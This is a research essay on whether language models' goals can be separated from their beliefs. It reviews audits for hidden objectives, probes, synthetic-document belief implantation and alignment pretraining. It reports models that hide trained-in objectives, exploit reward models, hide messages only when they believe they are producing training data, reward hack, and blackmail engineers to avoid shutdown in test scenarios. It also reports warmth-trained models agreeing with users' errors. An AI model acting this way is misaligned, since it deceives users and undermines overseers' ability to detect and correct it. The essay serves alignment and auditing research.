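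Nobody has a similar record of a network's goals. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used models' choices as a substitute. They repeatedly asked two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to choose which of two tasks to do, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a probe to predict the utilities from internal activity. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

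The probe finds a direction in the network's activity, and the researchers could push the activity along it. When they pushed up one task and pushed down the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first rose from about 1% to about 99%, depending on how hard they pushed. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. Their methods produced no comparable change in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. The researchers could therefore decode a state in Qwen but couldn't show that it drove the model's choices.

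The same probe also separated true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. This could mean that the models prefer to state truths, or that the direction marks something more general, such as agreement or approval. Gilg and colleagues mention earlier work on a smaller Qwen model in which a single direction affected judgements of both value and truth. If a single direction does affect both, an auditor who changed a model's choices by pushing along it would not know whether she had changed the model's preferences or its beliefs.

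Probes for beliefs are better supported overall than probes for goals, because researchers can check them against something other than the system's choices. This advantage shrinks outside board games, because the facts are harder to establish and a network may represent what people say rather than what is true. Gilg and colleagues also cite research in which features that seemed to mark factual statements changed during a conversation to fit the role the model was playing.

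Neither Gemma nor Qwen was tested on the third condition, that the goal stay fixed when the model's information changes. A task's score shouldn't stay fixed, because how much a model wants to do a task should depend on what it thinks the task would achieve. To test the condition, an experimenter would have to change what the model believes, for example by telling it that its translation would never reach the reader, and check whether the score fell as it would if the model cared about the reader.

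### Goals written in the prompt

In the clearest example of a state that can be decoded, drives behaviour and survives a change of circumstances, the researchers had assigned the goal themselves. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model programs to write in two to four steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose output indicated the next step. When they took this output from three tokens before the model began writing the code and fed it into a separate run of the same model, that run could describe the step in words more than 90% of the time. Transplanting the output into a program in another language made the model carry out the same step, with up to 96% success.

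As it wrote, the model repeatedly looked up the instructions and compared them with the code so far, rather than carrying this state forward. When the researchers replaced what a larger set of 250 heads read from the instructions, the model switched to the replacement step about 94% of the time. They also replaced the part of the heads' activity that tracked which steps were finished. About 57% of the time, the model then skipped to the step that this false record implied, compared with 3% when they used randomly chosen heads. The instructions work like a goal here and the record of progress like a belief, and the researchers could alter either one alone.

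Whether the model has a goal in this case depends on the definition. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that it doesn't if a goal must be one representation that lasts until the task is done, but that it does if an agent can look up its goal whenever it needs it. An auditor cares more about where the goal is stored. She can read the instructions in the prompt herself, so she worries about goals that training has left in the network's weights, and these goals may not show up in the network's activity until something triggers them.

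### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a goal of this kind in a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, and that further training had taught it to hide them. One was that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it doesn't suit them, and another was that reward models penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found its hidden objective of exploiting reward models (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

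A model's beliefs about reward models are distinct from its objective, because it could have accurate beliefs about what they score highly without aiming for high scores. A model that puts chocolate in a stew might be trying to raise its score, or it might have learned to favour adding chocolate regardless of the score. An auditor could tell these cases apart by convincing the model that reward models had begun to penalise chocolate and seeing whether it still added chocolate.

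| What the model has | Recipes at first | Recipes after the news |
|---|---|---|
| The belief, and a goal of pleasing reward models | Chocolate | No chocolate |
| A goal of adding chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| The belief, and no interest in reward models | No chocolate | No chocolate |

*Diff Mining* presents a tool that compares a model's word scores before and after a round of training and lists the words that stand out. For this model, the list included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". These words are excellent clues, but they are only concepts in Chalmers's sense. The tool could produce the same list for a model that had only read about the supposed biases.

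Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, using two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model, in some runs with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
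|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Pushing the model's activity towards "honesty" | 22.3% |
| Forcing the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another AI system wrote the varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped on the easiest group of models but never matched the best prompting tools overall. The honesty tool hurt the investigation because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

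Investigators often failed even when their tools gave them good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigators kept asking generic questions and missed the cheating. The investigator model was Haiku, which was small even by 2025 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of their tools.

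Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Having the model continue plain texts succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of document-trained models. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. A plausible reason is that documents give a model a description of itself, which it can repeat when prompted. If so, the easier audits may have found what the model believed about its own behaviour more often than what produced that behaviour.

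A correct guess in this test also identifies a behaviour, not necessarily a goal. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. It might have wanted Russia to do well, or it might have had mistaken beliefs about which policies would benefit everyone, but the investigator scored the same point either way. Researchers had deliberately instilled all the behaviours through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually.

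### Whose goals they are

Some researchers doubt that a language model has goals of its own. Language models are first trained to predict text, and predicting what a character will say requires representing what that character wants. On this view, as Gilg and colleagues describe it, a chatbot answers by predicting what a helpful AI assistant would say, and the goals it displays belong to that character. A probe that found the goal "deceive the user" might have detected only the model's representation of a villain's goal in a story it was writing.

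Experiments with different characters support part of this view. Gilg and colleagues instructed Gemma to play an evil character and compared how their probe scored harmful and harmless tasks. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones without the instruction and 1.15 higher with it. A probe trained on another system's summary of the same text showed no reversal, so the wording of the conversation alone doesn't seem to explain the change. They had trained the first probe on the assistant's choices, yet steering Gemma along its direction changed the choices of all six characters they tried. The network apparently reuses some machinery to represent the preferences of whichever character it is playing. They found no clear sign of an additional set of preferences shared by all the characters.

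One can reply that this makes little practical difference if the character is stable. If a chatbot plays the same assistant in every conversation, and that assistant books flights and writes code, the assistant's preferences determine which flights it books and what code it writes. An auditor can treat the assistant as an agent and test its beliefs and goals in the usual way. The comparison with a novelist also fails, because a novelist's villain can't act outside the book.

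The reply is convincing as long as the model keeps playing the same character. When Gilg and colleagues compared Qwen's default assistant with a version that further training had made sadistic, a probe trained on either one gave essentially no information about the other. So an audit of the assistant doesn't cover a character that appears later. An auditor also can't always learn enough by questioning the assistant. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but had learned not to disclose this as the assistant, and the investigator rarely noticed it in ordinary chat. When the investigator had the same network write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

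### What an audit can certify

If goals can be read only together with beliefs, an auditor can certify a goal and a belief as a pair. She might report that the recipe-writing model believes reward models like chocolate and acts as if it wants to please them. She could test this by telling the model about the new penalty and using a probe to check that it believed her, since probes for beliefs are better tested than probes for goals. If the model then stops adding chocolate, the result supports her account, because a model that simply liked chocolate would have kept adding it. If it keeps adding chocolate and the probe shows that it didn't believe her, she has learned nothing about its goal.

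The auditor's certificate should also list what the model believed during testing. Another model in *AuditBench* hides messages about the welfare of AI systems in its output, but only when it believes it is generating data to train other models. If the auditor never gave it reason to believe this, she could run thousands of tests and truthfully report finding no hidden messages.

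## Editing goals and beliefs in learned models

A developer who can retrain a model can, unlike an auditor, change a belief and see whether the goals stay the same, or change a goal and see whether the beliefs do. The engineer changed a goal when she set the warehouse robot's score for the charger to 0 and left its map of the aisles alone. In an active inference program, a developer would do this by changing the numbers in table C. A language model has no such table, so she has to train it further, change the instructions in the prompt, or alter the network's activity while it runs.

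A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that an edit has spread from beliefs to goals, or from goals to beliefs. A robot that learns an aisle is blocked takes another route to the same charger. A salesman who starts to care more about his commission may praise a car he still knows is bad. A test for spread therefore has to use cases where the intended edit should make no difference to behaviour.

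| Edit | If goals and beliefs are separate | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A new belief | The model pursues its old goals in the way the new belief recommends | It pursues other goals, even where the new belief is irrelevant |
| A new goal | The model acts differently but relies on the same facts | It relies on other facts, even where a mistake would defeat the new goal |

The test also needs a control, such as a second model with an equally large edit of another kind, because any retraining can damage a network.

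### False facts in synthetic documents

To give a model a false belief, researchers can have another model write thousands of news articles, textbook pages and reports that treat the false claim as true, then train the first model to predict that text. This is called synthetic document fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model). In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a version of a method that Wang and others had published earlier that year, training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One set of documents claimed that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

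They compared this method with two others on 24 false facts: a prompt written to be as convincing as possible, and AlphaEdit, which changes the particular weights that seem to store a fact. Models trained on documents generally used the false fact in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates several steps removed from it, such as what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Most kept the belief when told that someone had trained them on something false and that they should reason from first principles. Most also kept it through a four-turn debate with another model. Prompted models used the false facts too, but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit tended to implant one consequence of a fact without the rest.

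A model that aims to help bakers and believes that cakes need 450°F would write the same oven code, so these results fit the first row of the table. They don't prove that the goals stayed fixed, because Slocum and colleagues didn't measure goals before and after training. They also had to mix in the web pages and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the trained models brought up the implanted fact too often when answering unrelated questions, and a habit of talking about cakes is closer to a goal than to a belief.

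Implanted beliefs can also be inconsistent across tasks. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, which seems right for the gravity model at least. If so, an edit to "the belief" has no single target, and an experimenter who checks only one kind of question may miss much of what changed.

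Other edits change more than they should. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a false fact changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated beliefs used as controls. A model with 8 billion parameters kept the unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones. If editing one belief can change unrelated beliefs, a goal that changes after a belief is edited is weak evidence of a special link between goals and beliefs.

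These comparisons would be easier if researchers could switch a belief on and off in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* describes training models on synthetic documents, with the relevant facts stated in the prompt, so that they would learn to treat such statements as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs were weaker than those produced by training on one fact directly, and the models gave them up when a user kept objecting.

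### How a forecast can work as a goal

A model's beliefs about how AI systems behave differ from its beliefs about external objects such as ovens, because the model is itself an AI system. Suppose a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, is given a scene in which an AI assistant discovers that engineers are about to shut it down. The model forecasts what the assistant does next, and the software around the model writes out that forecast one word at a time. If the words are computer commands, the computer carries them out. The forecast of what the assistant will do then becomes what it does, although nothing in the process has ranked any outcomes.

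Suppose the model has learned about two kinds of assistant, loyal ones that resist shutdown 10% of the time and rogue ones that resist 90% of the time. If it gives the assistant in a scene a 0.6 chance of being loyal, it writes that assistant as resisting with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. Reading many documents about loyal assistants might raise the 0.6 to 0.9, which lowers the probability of resistance to 0.18. If the scene then includes a detail that is four times as common in stories about rogue assistants as in stories about loyal ones, the chance that this assistant is loyal falls from 0.9 to 0.69, and the probability of resistance rises to 0.35.

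Here a single distribution serves as both forecast and policy. Like the optimistic predictions in the dark room debate, it is self-fulfilling, so the model's own conduct would never prove it wrong. The documents change which character the model is likely to play, but the rogue assistant in the story may still have beliefs and goals as distinct from each other as any person's.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI has this effect. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI systems. For two of the models, synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave each model 4,174 two-option dilemmas in which one option would help an AI keep its power, avoid shutdown or achieve something similar. They had written synthetic documents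 for only some of these dilemmas.

| Text about AI in training | Bad option chosen, dilemmas with documents | Bad option chosen, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect that carried over to new dilemmas, while the effect of the bad ones was small and did not carry over. These figures alone can't show that the models' goals changed, because the models only had to pick an option. Tice and colleagues also describe the questions as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and a model that has read thousands of documents about well-behaved assistants should predict good behaviour.

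All four models then went through the same further training on conversations and on people's preferences between answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary web text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Yet the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to plenty of bad conduct may make it easier to train a model out of such conduct. If so, a model that believes AIs often misbehave doesn't have to keep a tendency to misbehave itself.

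The models retained their knowledge fairly well. Training on the good documents lowered the average score across seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. The model that had them throughout pretraining scored 51% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 53% for the model without them, and 74% compared with 85% on an easy science test. Each pretraining run was too expensive to repeat, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

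In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report a preliminary result about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They trained a model on documents that discussed whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, tends to reward hack, but gave no examples of it. This training could make reward hacking more or less common, and imitation can't explain the change because the documents contained no examples to copy.

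### Documents about Claude

Anthropic had a practical reason to pursue this. In tests built on fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs. In a test involving sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. As in the two-assistant sum above, the name is evidence about which character the model is supposed to continue.

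They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar dilemma and behaved well, but the average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which a user had the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice worked at least as well, with a tenth as much text. The model trained on these conversations also had the best overall score on a separate, broader test of misbehaviour.

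Another set of experiments changed what the model knew about Claude. Anthropic's constitution sets out how Claude should act and why. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. With enough of this data, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

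Models that could recall the constitution better also behaved better. This looks like a belief turning into a goal, but a Humean can reply that the model may already have tended to act as Claude would, and learned from the documents what Claude would do. As in Hume's fruit example, the new fact would then have changed a derived goal without changing the basic one. The effect of the name fits this account, because facts about Claude don't show how an assistant with another name would act.

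Two further results suggest that a model's knowledge of Claude's character can be separate from the character itself. When Kutasov and colleagues presented the same material as documents and as chat conversations, the documents were clearly better at teaching facts about the constitution, but only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The trained models also gave different answers to "what do you think?" and "what does Claude think?", even when the training included good examples of Claude's answers. If a single state held both the knowledge and the character, we would not expect the answers to differ.

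### Warmth and wrong answers

Edits to a model's character can also change what it says about the world. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the result and tested them on questions with known answers. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

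The training data contained no new falsehoods, so the change in goal seems to have caused the errors. It could have done so without damaging the models' beliefs, because a model can give a wrong answer without holding a wrong belief. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and adds that he thinks it is London. The model gives Paris a probability of 0.99, values a true answer at 1 and values agreeing with the user at *w*. It should say "Paris" if 0.99 is more than 0.01 + *w*. Once *w* passes 0.98, it will say "London", even though its belief hasn't changed. Ibrahim and colleagues did find that warm models agreed with users' mistakes more often. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

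Agreeing with the user can't be the whole explanation, because errors also rose when the user had expressed no opinion. Some of those errors may come from softening an unwelcome truth. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response". Such an answer is dangerous, but we can't infer from it what the model would rely on if nobody's feelings were involved.

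Other results from the same experiments suggest that the warm models kept most of their knowledge. They scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Two of the original models also made more errors when they were only instructed to be warm, though the increase was smaller and less consistent than with training. An instruction doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't have erased any facts stored there.

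Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than those of the original models. So something about warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the warm models' additional errors. Warmth probably changed which answers the models gave more than it changed what they had learned, but no one has yet checked this by using a truth probe on these models.

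### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one bad habit can change its general character. In 2025 Jan Betley and others trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and expressed hostile views about humans. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent this by pretraining models on documents about well-behaved AIs, but it didn't help.

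The two-assistant sum offers an explanation. A programmer who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely to be malicious than careful, so training on such code may raise the weight of malicious characters in every context. If so, an innocent reason for the bad behaviour should limit the spread. Work on what Anthropic calls inoculation prompting supports that prediction. Instructing a model to misbehave during training improves its behaviour once the instruction is removed. Kutasov and colleagues also found the reverse effect, in which training on good conduct reduced misconduct more when the prompt had told the assistant to stop at nothing. This fits the explanation, since good conduct despite a ruthless instruction is stronger evidence of a good character.

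So the effects of narrow training can spread without goals and facts about the world being mixed. They spread through an inference about the character, and good and bad characters can have the same knowledge of chemistry.

Steering gives more direct control over character, but it has side effects. In 2025 Runjin Chen and others identified "persona vectors", directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Pushing the activity away from a bad trait weakened the trait, but strong pushes also made the model less capable. Pushing towards the trait during training, so that the training had less left to change, did less damage. Using the same direction at different times had different side effects, which suggests that some of the damage came from the method of steering.

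### Cleaner edits

An early example of a local edit came from a small network trained to find cheese in a maze. In 2023 Alexander Turner and others found a few channels inside it that tracked the cheese, and by altering them they could redirect the network towards other places without retraining it. The network could still find its way around. But the edit may have changed a belief rather than a goal, because an agent that still wants cheese will also walk to the wrong square if it gets a false signal about where the cheese is. The coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied is a clearer case, because they could alter either its instructions or its record of progress without changing the other.

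Researchers have since made larger changes to models' behaviour with little loss of ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, while largely preserving general capability. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults studied. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well. Side effects that look unavoidable may therefore occur only because nobody has searched hard for a method that avoids them. General capability is a coarse measure, though, and a model could keep its score even if its beliefs about particular facts changed.

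Other edits fail because they don't spread far enough. Kutasov and colleagues report that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but that it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those dilemmas. The effects of training on political conversations spread to an intermediate degree. According to *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, they faded as questions moved further from the training topics, but still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias.

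Training can change a model's behaviour broadly, but the effect seems to depend on the model. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, improved behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was too poor for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. It is therefore hard to predict how far an edit will spread. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic needs to study its models' internals partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

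### Shared representations or blunt tools

These side effects may occur because goals and beliefs share a representation, so that nobody can change one without changing the other. Alternatively, the two may be separable, but current methods are too imprecise to separate them.

Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on a model's preferences, and it also distinguished true statements from false ones. This is some evidence that the model represents what is true and what is good in a single state. The effect of training on documents about AI is also evidence for this, since a pretrained model's prediction of how an assistant will behave is also its policy. But if a model had one state for both, training on either should spread widely, and many edits stay narrow. Blunt editing methods would explain both the narrow edits and the side effects, as well as why web pages in the training data, a larger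 model or a better search can reduce the side effects.

An experiment with warmth could help decide whether a model's goals can be separated from its beliefs. Researchers would take a thousand facts that a model knows and split them in half. They would train the model to be warm, penalizing any change in its answers about the first half, and then test it on the second half. They would repeat this with stronger and weaker penalties. They would also test the model on the facts both in a conversation with a sad user and in a task where only accuracy matters, such as entering a dose in a pharmacy's records.

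| Result on the second half of the facts | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The model is fully warm and makes no extra errors in either setting | The earlier method was blunt |
| It misleads sad users but fills in the records correctly | Its beliefs are intact, and comfort now outweighs honesty |
| Errors in both settings fall only when warmth falls too | Warmth and factual beliefs share a representation |

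The third result would be the hardest to interpret, because a better penalty might still succeed. Researchers would have to see the same trade-off with several methods and in larger models before attributing it to sharing, whereas a single success would prove that a clean edit is possible.

Researchers should also run the experiment in the other direction. They could train a model on documents reporting that AI assistants often blackmail people, while penalizing any change in its own conduct on half of a set of dilemmas. If the model then predicted that other assistants would blackmail people but did not do so itself in the remaining dilemmas, this would suggest that the training had changed its beliefs without changing its goals. This edit is probably harder to make cleanly. A fact about ovens affects a model's conduct only by changing how it pursues its goals, whereas a fact about AI assistants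 can also change what kind of assistant it takes itself to be.
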